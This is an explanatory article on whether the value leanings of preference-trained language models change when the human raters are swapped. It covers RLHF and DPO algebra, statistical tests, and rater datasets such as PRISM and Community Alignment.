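# Swapping the Raters: Do the Value Tilts of Aligned Language Models Depend on Who Gives the Feedback?

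## How raters shape a language model's values

To build a chatbot, developers first train a language model to continue text, most of it from the web. They later adjust the model through preference training, in which people called raters compare its answers and mark the ones they prefer. The finished chatbot often favours some values over others when it gives advice, and the raters are an obvious possible cause.

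Suppose two teams train the same language model by the same method, but one collects its comparisons from people in Ohio and the other from people in Uttar Pradesh, India. A user then tells both models about a job offer in a distant city and ageing parents who want help with the family shop. Both models suggest that the user think about what they themselves want from life. On grief, both recommend time, rest and perhaps a therapist, and neither mentions prayer. The models may match because the two groups of raters agreed. Or the raters may have disagreed, but something the teams had in common (the method, the written instructions, the answers they compared or the starting model) outweighed their disagreement. It may also be that the models differ and the test was too crude to show it.

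### Value tilts and how to measure them

A value tilt is a leaning in a model's answers towards one end of a value dimension, such as secular over traditional. Researchers measure it by giving the model a set of prompts, coding each answer according to a rule, and averaging the codes. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) code a secular answer as 1, a balanced one as 0.5 and a traditional one as 0, so a model that averages well above 0.5 has a secular tilt.

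Few teams can afford to pay people to label thousands of answers, so they often use an LLM judge, a language model that scores or ranks the answers of other models. Zhang and colleagues built a judge on OpenAI's GPT-4o that receives two answers and the name of a value, and picks the answer that fits the value better. On answers they had already labelled, it was right 80 to 91 per cent of the time, depending on the language and the value dimension. That is accurate enough to detect a strong tilt, but a small difference between two models is harder to detect because the judge's errors can obscure it. If those errors mostly favour one side, they can also make a tilt appear where there is none.

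Several studies of this question use the same two dimensions, which the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from decades of national opinion surveys. According to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), the first dimension, from traditional to secular-rational values, measures how large a role religious doctrine plays in a society. Traditional values also go with deference to authority, strong ties between parents and children, and national pride. The second dimension, from survival to self-expression values, measures how free people are from obligations to kin when they plan their lives. Zhang and colleagues describe the survival pole as economic and physical security and the self-expression pole as individual autonomy. The question about grief mostly tests the first dimension, and the question about the family shop mostly tests the second.

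The scale has the merit of stability: countries have kept much the same positions relative to each other since the early 1980s. It needs some care all the same. Inglehart and Welzel built it to compare whole societies, and forty raters hired in Columbus may sit far from the American average. That average is itself fairly traditional for a rich country, which makes the imagined match odder, since neither Ohio nor Uttar Pradesh is an obvious source of secular advice. The two dimensions also move together. As populations grow richer and better educated they tend to become both more secular and more self-expressive, so a model that leans both ways may have one leaning that researchers have measured twice. (The World Values Survey calls the shift moral progress. Nobody has to agree in order to use the scale.)

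### From base model to trained model

Much of today's preference training derives from a method that OpenAI published in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT and recorded in unusual detail who made which choice. Practice has changed, but the steps are still recognisable, and values can enter at each one.

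Pretraining, the long first stage of training, adjusts a network until it predicts the next word of its training text well. The resulting model continues whatever document it is given. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives such a model the beginning of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model names George W. Bush, then continues with scraps of web text about online gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Developers usually correct this with instruction tuning, which is further training on example questions with good answers. Preference training can begin before or after instruction tuning, and "base model" here means the version it begins from.

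The developer decides what text goes into pretraining. If that text holds more secular than religious advice about grief, the base model will probably reproduce the imbalance. The example answers then introduce the values of their writers, who for InstructGPT were hired contractors. Stronger language models now write most such examples, Lambert reports, so an older model's tilt can pass to a new one before any rater has seen an answer. How much of the base model's character survives later training is unsettled. On one view, post-training (everything after pretraining) mostly brings out behaviour the base model already has. Lambert expects this to hold for light training recipes but not for the compute-heavy ones at the frontier.

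Raters' influence also depends on the prompts, the questions and tasks to which the model responds. Most of the prompts behind InstructGPT's comparisons came from OpenAI's customers, who had joined through a waitlist that began with the company's own employees. More than 96 per cent of the data was in English. Few of the prompts touched on values directly. About 8 per cent of those in the training set for comparisons asked for opinionated content, and about 1 per cent asked for a moral judgment. Raters can teach a model very little about a subject such as prayer if few prompts lead to it. Anything the model learns about values must therefore come largely from comparisons of stories, emails and lists of ideas.

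For each prompt, the model then writes several candidate answers for raters to choose among. The developer decides which model writes them, how many it writes and how much randomness it uses. InstructGPT's raters saw between four and nine at a time. Zhang and colleagues illustrate why this step matters with a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, others a secular one about how healing takes time. If the model almost never writes the religious reply, no rater can choose it, and the data will contain nothing about that preference. The raters in Uttar Pradesh might all be devout and still have only secular replies to rank.

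Raters' choices are also constrained by annotation guidelines, which include written instructions and definitions as well as the training and screening of raters. According to Lambert, the company buying the data and the vendor supplying it agree on the instructions, which can be long and detail many priorities and corner cases. At OpenAI, researchers wrote the instructions, answered raters' questions in a shared chat room, and selected contractors partly by how often they agreed with the researchers' own rankings. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that InstructGPT hedged too much partly because they had told raters to reward epistemic humility.

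OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rate outputs for InstructGPT, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. Of the nineteen who answered a demographic survey, roughly a fifth were Filipino, another fifth Bangladeshi, and 17 per cent American. Judging by those nineteen, a tilt in InstructGPT's values is unlikely to come from American raters alone. Two raters agreed on a comparison about 73 per cent of the time, which leaves considerable room for personal taste or conviction. But most comparisons had only one rater, to save money, so the data seldom show where a second person would have chosen differently. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional raters follow their instructions or "their innate values".

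Developers can turn these choices into changes in the language model by first training a reward model to score answers. The reward model usually starts as a copy of the language model, altered so that it outputs a single number, and training adjusts it until the answers raters preferred score higher than the ones they rejected. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

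At this stage OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The raters influenced those answers only through the reward model, which had to generalize from their choices to cases they never saw. A standard reward model also takes no input identifying the rater. If six raters in ten prefer the secular condolence, it gets a somewhat higher score, and reinforcement learning can then lead the language model to produce secular condolences habitually.

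*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that needs no separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and updates are largest for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. The model does not have to write new answers during training, so DPO is simpler than reinforcement learning and takes less compute. DPO became popular with open research groups from late 2023.

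Both methods keep the model close to where it started. Reinforcement learning applies a penalty that grows as the model drifts from the starting model, and DPO limits drift by measuring every change against a frozen copy of the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues show that, in the ideal result, each answer's probability is its old probability multiplied by a factor that rises with its reward. An answer that the starting model almost never gave will therefore stay rare unless its reward is very high. This makes it harder for raters to instill unusual preferences, and the developer controls how far their feedback can move the model.

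After training a model, developers can collect new comparisons of its answers and train it again, so the early raters' preferences help determine which answers later raters see. Developers can also use an LLM judge to make the comparisons, not just the measurements, which leaves no human raters to replace. Lambert writes that in academic work such synthetic preferences perform about as well as human ones, although the leading laboratories still treat their human data as a competitive advantage.

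### What it means to swap the raters

Raters are one influence among many. A rater pool is the group of people whose ratings or choices supply the training signal. In a rater swap, researchers retrain the same model by the same method on feedback from a different pool, such as one from Uttar Pradesh instead of Ohio, and keep the rest of the training the same as far as they can. This takes some care because raters may contribute to more than one stage of training. InstructGPT's contractors also wrote example answers for instruction tuning, so replacing only their comparisons would have left part of their influence in place.

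A tilt is rater-invariant if it stays the same, within a stated margin, when the rater pool changes. The term applies to individual tilts, not whole models, since one swap could change a model's advice about grief but not its advice about the family shop. Whether a tilt is rater-invariant also depends on which pools the researchers compared. English-speaking graduates in Columbus and in Lucknow, India, may have more in common with each other than with their neighbours, so swapping one group for the other is a mild test.

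Whether a model's value tilts depend on its raters determines where a developer should spend money. Lambert puts a small contract for preference data at around 500,000 dollars. If a tilt comes from the raters, the developer can change it by recruiting other people or by giving some people's choices more weight. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) argue in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* that who is in the rater pool and how their choices are combined implicitly define whose values a model learns, and that many pools are convenience samples, made up of whoever was easy to hire. They propose drawing a representative panel by lot, much as a citizens' assembly does, or keeping all the raters and weighting each by their chance of being selected for such a panel.

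Such a panel can correct only the part of a tilt that comes from the raters. If the candidate answers are all secular, even a perfectly representative group of Indians or Americans will choose among secular answers, and the developer will have paid for new data only to get a model that gives much the same advice. The developer then has to use more varied candidate answers, different guidelines or a different base model.

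Whether the value tilts depend on the raters also affects who is responsible for them. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned InstructGPT to the preferences of a particular group, "mostly our labelers and researchers", and not to human values at large. A company can replace its labelers by changing vendors, but the researchers who write the guidelines and choose the base model would remain.

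## What a change of raters can and cannot show

If changing the raters changes the model's advice about grief or the family shop, the explanation is usually simple. Unchanged advice has seven possible explanations, only one of which is that the two groups of raters wanted the same thing.

### When a tilt moves

Two training runs seldom produce the same model, even on the same data, because chance affects things like the order of the training examples. Researchers therefore need to estimate same-pool variation, which is how much the results differ between retrainings on random halves of one pool or with different random seeds. They could randomly split the Ohio raters in half, train one model on each half, and repeat this with several other splits. If two Ohio models typically differ by four percentage points in how often they give secular advice, a five-point gap between Ohio and Uttar Pradesh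 is probably noise. A twenty-point gap would mean that the tilt depends on the raters. The Uttar Pradesh pool should be the same size as each Ohio half, since smaller pools give noisier results.

Sana and colleagues proposed drawing panels of raters by lot, but they trained on only one panel, of 145 people drawn from 1,394 raters in a public dataset. They calculated their confidence intervals by resampling an LLM judge's rankings of the finished models, so the intervals show how consistently the judge ranks those particular models. They don't account for how the models might vary with the panel, and another 145 people drawn by the same lottery might have produced a noticeably different model.

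Pools can also differ in ways unrelated to their raters' values. The panel supplied 5,737 comparisons and the full pool 57,750. Sana and colleagues trained every model for the same number of steps, and the panel's model ended up further from its starting point. They then retrained it for 2,200 steps instead of 3,538 to match the size of the changes, and the models' ranking stayed the same. This check was useful, but it does not replace testing a second panel.

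Ideally both pools compare the same answers, and compare each pair equally often. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows why, using a toy model with three possible answers, A, B and C. Raters like B best and C least. The model has one adjustable number, and it can make A more likely only by making B less likely. If most of the comparisons are between A and C, DPO makes A more likely, and B, the raters' favourite, ends up less likely than before training. Unlimited clean data would not prevent this. Two pools with identical tastes could therefore produce different models because one had mostly compared A with C and the other A with B. Real language models are far more flexible, but they too have far fewer adjustable numbers than there are possible answers.

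### Seven reasons why a tilt may stay

The two pools of raters may really have agreed. Researchers can check this before training by having both pools judge the same pairs of answers. If 70 per cent of the Ohio raters and 68 per cent of those in Uttar Pradesh pick the secular condolence, the swap barely changes the feedback the model learns from. The pairs have to bear on the tilt, because two pools can agree on thousands of comparisons of emails and still disagree about prayer.

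If the pools disagreed but the swap didn't move the model's tilt, there may have been too little data or training to carry the disagreement into the model. Researchers can check this with a positive control, a training run that should move the tilt. They could relabel the Ohio comparisons so that the traditional answer always wins, then train with the same number of pairs and steps. If the model's advice still doesn't change, the swap could not have changed it either, and its null result means very little. If the advice does change, the swap may still have been too weak a test, because real pools are seldom unanimous. A control in which the traditional answer wins 60 per cent of the time would be closer to a real disagreement. If that control fails with the original amount of data but works with ten times as much, the swap had too little data.

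The LLM judge may have missed a real difference. Researchers usually apply one judge to both models, so a constant bias in its scores cancels out when they subtract one model's score from the other's. Random errors shrink the gap instead, so if a judge codes 85 per cent of answers correctly, whichever way they lean, a true gap of ten points becomes seven. The problem is worse if the judge fails to recognise a value. Advice to consult one's elders may express deference to authority in Lucknow, but if the judge codes it as neutral, both models will get the same score. Repeating the measurement doesn't help much, because the same judge can make the same mistake each time. Sana and colleagues collected five rankings per question from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had also written the questions, and the five mostly agreed, but that doesn't rule out a shared error. A better check is to have people from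 both rater pools code a sample of the answers by hand, or to add a judge from another developer.

The remaining explanations are things the two training runs had in common. If the candidate answers were all secular, researchers can give the same two pools of raters a more varied set, as some have done, with a religious reply to each question about grief. If the resulting models differ from each other, the original candidates had kept the earlier models similar.

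Shared annotation guidelines can have a similar effect, because raters in both countries may have followed them instead of their own convictions. To test this, researchers can split each pool at random, give one half the guidelines, and ask the other half to pick whichever answer they would rather receive. If raters in Ohio and Uttar Pradesh disagree more without the guidelines, and the models trained on their feedback also differ more, the guidelines were suppressing the disagreement.

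To test whether the base model causes the tilt, researchers can repeat the swap with a different base model, perhaps a version of the original first trained on traditional advice. If the final tilt follows the base model's whichever pool of raters gives the feedback, the base model is the main cause. To test the training method, they can keep the base model and the feedback the same and change the method, for instance by loosening the penalty that keeps the trained model close to the base model.

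Several of these explanations can be true at once. The effects of the method and the base model are especially hard to separate, because the method penalizes the trained model for moving away from the base model.

### From votes to a tilt

Take one question about grief, and suppose that only two answers are possible, one secular and one traditional. Let b be the base model's probability of giving the secular answer and q the trained model's. A reward model gives the secular answer the score r_S and the traditional one r_T. Reinforcement learning looks for the q that maximises the average score minus a penalty:

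q·r_S + (1 − q)·r_T − β·[q·log(q/b) + (1 − q)·log((1 − q)/(1 − b))]

The expression in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when q equals b and grows as they move apart. The developer chooses β, the strength of the penalty. A large β keeps the trained model close to the base model, and a small one lets the scores dominate. At the best q the derivative of the whole expression is zero:

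(r_S − r_T) − β·[log(q/(1 − q)) − log(b/(1 − b))] = 0

The fraction q/(1 − q) is the odds of a secular answer. Solving for it gives

q/(1 − q) = b/(1 − b) × exp((r_S − r_T)/β)

This formula is Rafailov and colleagues' rule for the ideal result, applied to two answers. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof for any number of answers, where the formula also holds for the odds between any two of them.

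The raters come in through the Bradley–Terry model, the usual assumption in reward modelling. It holds that the chance of a rater choosing one answer over another depends only on the gap between their scores. If p is the share of raters who prefer the secular answer, then p = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_S − r_T))), so the gap r_S − r_T equals log(p/(1 − p)). Putting this into the previous equation gives

trained odds = base-model odds × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

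*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) proves this for RLHF and DPO. The proof assumes that the Bradley–Terry model holds, that the data contain the true share of raters on each side, and that training optimises its objective perfectly.

Suppose the base model gives the secular condolence 95 per cent of the time, which is odds of 19 to 1. Pool A prefers the secular answer 60 to 40, and pool B prefers the traditional one by the same margin. With β = 1, training on pool A's feedback multiplies the odds by 1.5, and training on pool B's divides them by 1.5. The resulting models give the secular answer 96.6 and 92.7 per cent of the time. Pool B's model gives the traditional answer only about one time in fourteen, although most of the pool preferred it and nothing in the training malfunctioned. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*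 (2026) discusses cases where a model trained with RLHF still gives the less popular answer more often, and treats them as the correct solution to the stated objective when the penalty is too strong or the reward model is inaccurate.

With β = 0.1, the value Sana and colleagues used, the factor of 1.5 becomes 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. Pool A's model is now 99.9 per cent secular and pool B's only 24.8 per cent. Pool B's model becomes less than half secular when β falls below roughly 0.14. With the same data, a team that chose a β of 0.2 would get secular models from both pools and might conclude that raters hardly matter, while a team that chose 0.1 would find opposite tilts.

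Strong optimisation has a different defect, which is that it preserves which answer the majority favours but hides the size of the majority. Suppose the base model gives the two answers equally often, and 55 per cent of one pool of raters and 90 per cent of another favour the secular one. With β = 0.05, the exponent is 20, so the first pool's model gives the secular answer 98.2 per cent of the time and the second pool's model gives it practically always. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that, with no penalty at all, a preference of 51 to 49 is enough for the model to give only the majority's answer.

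Weak optimisation tends to preserve the base model's tilt, and strong optimisation exaggerates whatever majority exists among the raters. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, trace much of the loss of variety in trained models to the objective itself, since a weak KL penalty usually makes the ideal result a distribution with a single peak. They also note that when two answers have equal rewards, training leaves their relative probabilities unchanged, however weak the penalty. A pool of raters that splits exactly 50 to 50 therefore cannot move the base model's tilt at any β, so raters from a country bitterly divided over religion might change the model no more than people with no opinion.

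In this two-answer case, the model reproduces every pool's actual shares only if the base model gives both answers equal probability and β is 1. Base models rarely do. When Xiao and colleagues sampled two answers to each prompt from a version of Llama-2-7B before preference training, the model usually gave one a far higher probability than the other, perhaps because the answers differed in length. They propose replacing the penalty with a bonus for variety, which in theory makes the trained model match the raters' shares. A practical variant reduced the mismatch with the reward model by 29 per cent on Llama-2-7B and 41 per cent on the smaller OPT-1.3B. This variant could also be used to test the standard method. If two pools' models look the same after standard training but differ under the variant, the standard method obscured the difference.

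Retained variation is the difference between the models trained for two human groups, expressed as a percentage of the difference between the groups themselves. Pools A and B differed by 20 points. With β = 1 their models differ by 3.9 points, so retained variation is about 20 per cent. With β = 0.1 it is over 370 per cent, because training has magnified the disagreement. For the 55 and 90 per cent pools it is about 5 per cent. A published figure, such as the 18 per cent in PLURAL, a project that trained models for different groups, therefore reflects the training set-up at least as much as the people.

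These numbers all describe the ideal result, and real training can stop well short of it. Chen and colleagues note that most preference datasets have only one rater per comparison or publish only the majority's choice, so the true p is usually unknown. The algebra also assumes that the model can take on any set of probabilities, which Gopalan and colleagues dispute for real networks. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies tasks where an answer passes or fails, predicts that at very low β, a model unable to reach the ideal distribution will drift towards repeating fewer and fewer answers.

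Chen and colleagues measured the shortfall on four open models by checking how often each assigned a higher probability to the answer raters preferred than to the one they rejected. For Zephyr-7B, a model trained with DPO, the rate was 54 per cent after adjusting for length, when ideal training would typically have reached 98. Across the four models, the gap ranged from 19 to 59 points. DPO rarely reversed the order in which the base model ranked two answers. If the same happened to pool B's model, it would stay secular even at β = 0.1. The models tested are small and date from 2023 and 2024, and the measure concerns the probability of particular texts, so the shortfall may be smaller for something as broad as secular advice. Still, these results make the base model a more plausible explanation for an unchanged tilt than it would be based on the formula alone.

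### Minorities inside a pool

So far each pool has had a single p, as if its members were interchangeable. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) show that when groups of raters have different preferences, a standard reward model represents a group worse the smaller it is and the more it differs from the others. The model has no information about which rater made each judgment, so it fits the data best when its predictions equal the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the data.

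They tested this on Tulu2-7B, an open language model, with two groups of raters simulated by GPT-4. When the groups were equal in size, the reward model correctly predicted one group's choices 67 per cent of the time and the other's 70 per cent. When one group was twice as large, accuracy for the smaller group dropped to 49 per cent. At ten to one it was 42 per cent, worse than chance, while accuracy for the larger group was 72 per cent. Simulated groups with sharply contrasting tastes probably exaggerate the effect, since real believers and unbelievers agree about a good deal. But the averaging comes from the method, so it would happen with real people too.

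A rater swap can therefore change the make-up of a pool a great deal while hardly changing the model. Suppose devout raters prefer a religious condolence to a secular one 90 per cent of the time, and other raters do so 20 per cent of the time. Raters would then choose the secular condolence 73 per cent of the time in a pool that is 10 per cent devout, and 59 per cent of the time in one that is 30 per cent devout. If the base model gives both kinds equally often and β = 0.1, a model trained on either pool would give secular condolences more than 97 per cent of the time. Anyone who looked only at the models might wrongly conclude that the raters' religion made no difference to the feedback.

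Researchers can find such a minority by breaking down the raters' choices by group, or by training a separate reward model for each group. Chakraborty and colleagues infer the groups from patterns in the choices, fit a reward model to each, and train the language model to do as well as possible for whichever group is currently worst off. In one test, GPT-4, judging by the minority's standards, preferred the resulting model's answers to the original model's 60 per cent of the time. When the model was trained with a single reward model on a ten-to-one pool, the figure was 45 per cent.

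### Showing that two models match

A tilt is not shown to be rater-invariant just because a test finds no statistically significant difference between the models. Suppose the Ohio model scores 0.72 on the secular scale and the Uttar Pradesh model 0.66, with a standard error of 0.05 for the difference. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.16. It includes zero, so the difference is not significant, but it also includes a gap of 0.16, which any user would notice. A smaller study would have a wider interval and be more likely to find "no difference", so a team that hoped for that result could get it by collecting less data.

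An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that the models match. Before seeing any results, the researchers set a margin, the largest difference they would regard as too small to matter, such as 0.05. They then test whether the data rule out a true difference of 0.05 or more in each direction, and conclude that the models match within the margin only if the data rule out both. At the usual 5 per cent level, this is the same as requiring the 90 per cent confidence interval to lie entirely between −0.05 and 0.05. A difference of 0.01 with a standard error of 0.02 passes. The difference of 0.06 above fails, and the researchers can say only that their experiment didn't settle the matter. A statistically significant difference can still pass if it is tiny.

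The standard error has to reflect how much models trained on feedback from the same pool differ from each other. Ten thousand test answers from one Ohio model and one Uttar Pradesh model would give a very small standard error, but only for the difference between those two models. The researchers need several retrained models per pool, which is expensive.

The margin also has to reflect how far the raters disagreed. If the pools were 20 points apart, a five-point margin would let a tilt count as rater-invariant even if the models had retained nearly a quarter of the disagreement. Percentage-point differences can also mislead near 0 or 100 per cent. At β = 1, pools A and B produced models that were 96.6 and 92.7 per cent secular. These would count as equal under a five-point margin, yet pool B's model gives traditional advice more than twice as often. Setting the margin on the ratio of the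 two models' odds avoids this problem. The base-model odds cancel out of that ratio, so it is 2.25 here whether the base model was 95 or 50 per cent secular. However, this approach requires a larger test, because 200 answers from each model would include only about 7 traditional ones from pool A's model and 15 from pool B's.

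## Preference datasets that record who the raters are

Most public preference datasets cannot support a rater swap because they do not show who made each choice. Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a widely used set of about 169,000 comparisons, came from 115 people, and Zhang and colleagues note that 28 of them supplied most of it, but the published version omits rater identities. Some newer datasets describe their raters, although *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of how to adapt models to individual users, found few detailed enough for that work.

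A fair swap depends on what else in a dataset changes when the raters change, so a record of who they are is not enough. If the Ohio raters had mostly discussed abortion and the Uttar Pradesh raters had mostly discussed cricket, two models trained on their choices could differ for reasons unrelated to the raters' values.

### Raters who chose their own topics

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* through Prolific, a website for paid studies. In late 2023, the participants filled in a survey on their age, religion, education and values, then talked to a selection of 21 language models. The task took about 70 minutes, and they earned £9 an hour.

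Kirk and colleagues asked each participant to have six conversations: two about anything, two about something that mattered to them, and two about something controversial in their community. The participant wrote an opening prompt, up to four models answered in about 50 words each, and the participant scored every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The highest-scoring model then continued the conversation, offering two answers at each further turn. Kirk and colleagues deliberately gave no guidelines on what makes a good answer, so written rules are unlikely to explain any similarity between groups.

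However, each prompt has only one rater, and the topics partly depend on who that rater is. Kirk and colleagues sorted the opening prompts into 22 topics and tested whether gender, age, birthplace, ethnicity and religion predicted which topics people raised. About 11 per cent of the relationships were significant at a level where chance alone would produce 1 per cent. Americans asked about abortion more often than participants from any other region, and older people raised elections and travel more often than younger people did. The American ratings would therefore cover more answers about abortion than ratings from Asia, so models trained on the two sets might treat the subject differently even if both groups had identical tastes. The difference in topics is moderate, since most small clusters of similar prompts came from a demographic mix at least as varied as random sampling would give.

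Raters in PRISM also influence which answers they see. Two groups that prefer different models in the opening turn will compare different answers in later turns, so a careful rater swap would use only the opening turns.

The size of the groups is another limit. Kirk and colleagues aimed for 300 people each in the United States and the United Kingdom, matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. The samples came out somewhat skewed, and Zhang and colleagues count 473 people in the balanced part. In other countries, Kirk and colleagues ran 33 separate national studies, balanced by gender where possible, with roughly 900 people in total. The average country therefore has fewer than 30 people, who together supplied about 500 sets of rated answers. Researchers can merge countries into regions, but a group labelled "Asia" would then contain only Prolific users from a few Asian countries.

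HUMAINE has a much larger sample from fewer places. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, gathered judgments of 28 models from 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. All three work for Prolific, which supplied the participants. They recruited 22 groups, each defined by country and one other trait (age, ethnicity or politics), such as Britons aged 55 or over. Each participant picked a topic and sent every message to two anonymous models. After at least three turns, they chose a winner or a tie, overall and on four narrower qualities such as communication style.

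In HUMAINE, the pairs of models change with the raters as well as the topics. The pairing software ran a separate tournament for each of the 22 groups and favoured pairs whose outcome was hard to predict. If young Americans had shown a clear preference between two models, they would tend to see that pair less often, while older Americans might still be comparing it. This matters little for ranking the models, because a Bradley–Terry ranking can handle uneven pairing. But anyone who trained on the raw choices would be using a different mixture of comparisons for each group, and Gopalan and colleagues showed with a toy model that this difference alone can make two models diverge.

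### Raters who judged the same answers

Zhang and colleagues designed the Community Alignment dataset partly to provide the overlap that PRISM lacks. In two waves in 2025, a data-labelling company hired 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They made 233,319 comparisons, 66 per cent of them in languages other than English. Raters began with prompts the researchers supplied and later wrote their own. They chose among four answers from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which had been instructed to represent diverse values when writing most of them. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of answers.

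This overlap covers only opening turns, because raters wrote all later prompts themselves. It is also weaker between countries than within them. Professional translators translated the 1,146 original English prompts into the other four languages, so the figure of 2,582 presumably counts each translation separately. Zhang and colleagues mention no translators for the answers, which suggests that the model wrote new ones in each language. If so, an American and an Italian who received versions of the same prompt were choosing among different answers.

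The supplied prompts avoid many of the subjects on which people's values clash. Zhang and colleagues had a language model draft them and told it to leave out politics, hate speech, and mental or emotional health, among other subjects. The prompts mostly cover writing, travel, shopping, planning and career advice. The job offer in a distant city would fit among them, but the question about grief probably would not.

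The company paid between 28 and 90 dollars an hour, depending on the rater's country and education. Raters were instructed to rely on their own preferences and ignore what the company or anyone else might value. They first completed ten practice tasks. Some tasks were attention tests in which only one of the four answers was relevant to the prompt, and raters who failed two of these had to leave. Raters also explained their choices in writing, and auditors graded a sample of the explanations. A batch of 500 raters could move on only when it had passed 85 per cent of its attention tests and at least 85 per cent of its graded explanations were of medium quality or better. Audits continued during the main phase, and Zhang and colleagues removed more than 350 people in all.

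These checks were meant to catch careless work, but they also affected who could take part. The instructions were in English, and raters had to write their explanations in English so that managers could audit them. A Hindi speaker in Lucknow needed enough English to explain why one Hindi answer was better than another.

In DICES, far more raters judged the same conversations, though only for safety. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) uses conversations of up to five turns in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. For DICES-350, 123 American raters each judged all 350 conversations. For DICES-990, 173 raters in the United States and India each judged some of the 990 conversations, so each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings. Aroyo and colleagues say three to five is usual.

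Researchers can swap raters within DICES-350 while keeping the prompts, replies and questions the same, but the raters judged one reply at a time rather than comparing replies. They answered "Yes", "No" or "Unsure" to detailed questions about harm, bias, misinformation and political controversy. Even the overall question, which *SimBench* (2025) reproduces, lists kinds of unsafe content before asking whether the reply is unsafe for any reason. Such lists act as annotation guidelines and may have made the raters agree more. Researchers could use the ratings to train a model that scores safety, but they contain little about religious or secular advice.

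Quality control in DICES could also have removed real opinions. Aroyo and colleagues dropped 19 of the 123 raters for poor work, and one warning sign was giving every conversation the same label. A rater who sincerely found every reply harmless would have shown the same sign. Of the 104 who remained, 49 belonged to Generation Z, although the plan had called for three age groups of equal size.

| Dataset | Countries | Raters | Overlap on the same items | Language | Source of prompts | Instructions for judging |
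|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Raters born in 75 countries; largest samples in US and UK | 1,500 | One rater per prompt | 99% English | Raters | No guidelines on what makes a good answer |
| Community Alignment | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India | 3,603 | At least 10 raters on each of 2,582 prompts | 34% English; otherwise French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi | Researchers, then raters | Follow personal preferences and ignore what others may value |
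| DICES-350 | US | 123, or 104 after quality checks | Every rater on all 350 conversations | English | People trying to provoke a chatbot | Answer questions on 16 safety criteria |
| DICES-990 | US, India | 173 | 60–70 ratings per conversation | English | People trying to provoke a chatbot | Answer questions on 24 safety criteria |
| HUMAINE | US, UK | 23,404 | None | English | Raters | Name a winner or a tie, overall and on four qualities |

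### How much raters disagree before any training

PRISM's participants disagreed both across regions and within them. When Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models separately for each region, one small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa. Some of that movement is probably noise, since rankings based on random samples of 100 people also varied widely. Americans also disagreed with one another. The model they chose most often won only 45 per cent of the time when it appeared among the opening answers.

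An average can hide this kind of disagreement. Kirk and colleagues simulated small panels, each of which picked its favourite model for everyone. Compared with representative panels of 100, panels of 100 white Americans tended to pick models that the population as a whole rated higher, but non-white Americans were worse off with those picks.

Age divided raters most in HUMAINE. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 or over. In the United Kingdom, it fell from second in the younger group to tenth in the older one. Petrova and colleagues didn't show that values caused these differences, and older people may just dislike a chatty style. When participants compared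 the models on "Trust, Ethics & Safety", 65 per cent of comparisons ended in a tie, compared with 10 per cent when they chose an overall winner. In ordinary conversations, people often have a clear favourite without seeing any ethical difference between the models, so training a model on these choices would teach it little about values, whichever group made the choices.

National differences may matter less than expected. In a separate survey of 15,000 people in Community Alignment's five countries, Zhang and colleagues found wide variation within each country on the secular and self-expression scales but no large differences between countries. Narrower groups also vary internally. On a standard measure of reliability, Latine raters in DICES-350 agreed with one another more than other groups did. When Aroyo and colleagues measured how many raters gave the most popular answer, white raters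 agreed most and multiracial raters least. Researchers who describe a group as united should therefore state which measure they used.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for the preferences expressed in seven datasets, including PRISM and Community Alignment. They represented the meaning of each answer as a list of numbers, subtracted one answer's list from the other's, and trained a small network called a sparse autoencoder on the differences. The network learned 32 recurring features for each dataset and described a typical pair of answers using about four of them. A language model then named each feature from examples. Finally, the researchers estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen, holding length constant.

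Across the datasets, raters tended to prefer direct, relevant answers and structured formatting. In Community Alignment, directness raised an answer's chance of winning by 36 percentage points, while using paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered it by 48. Both preferences would probably persist if the raters were swapped, but neither is a value tilt in the sense used here.

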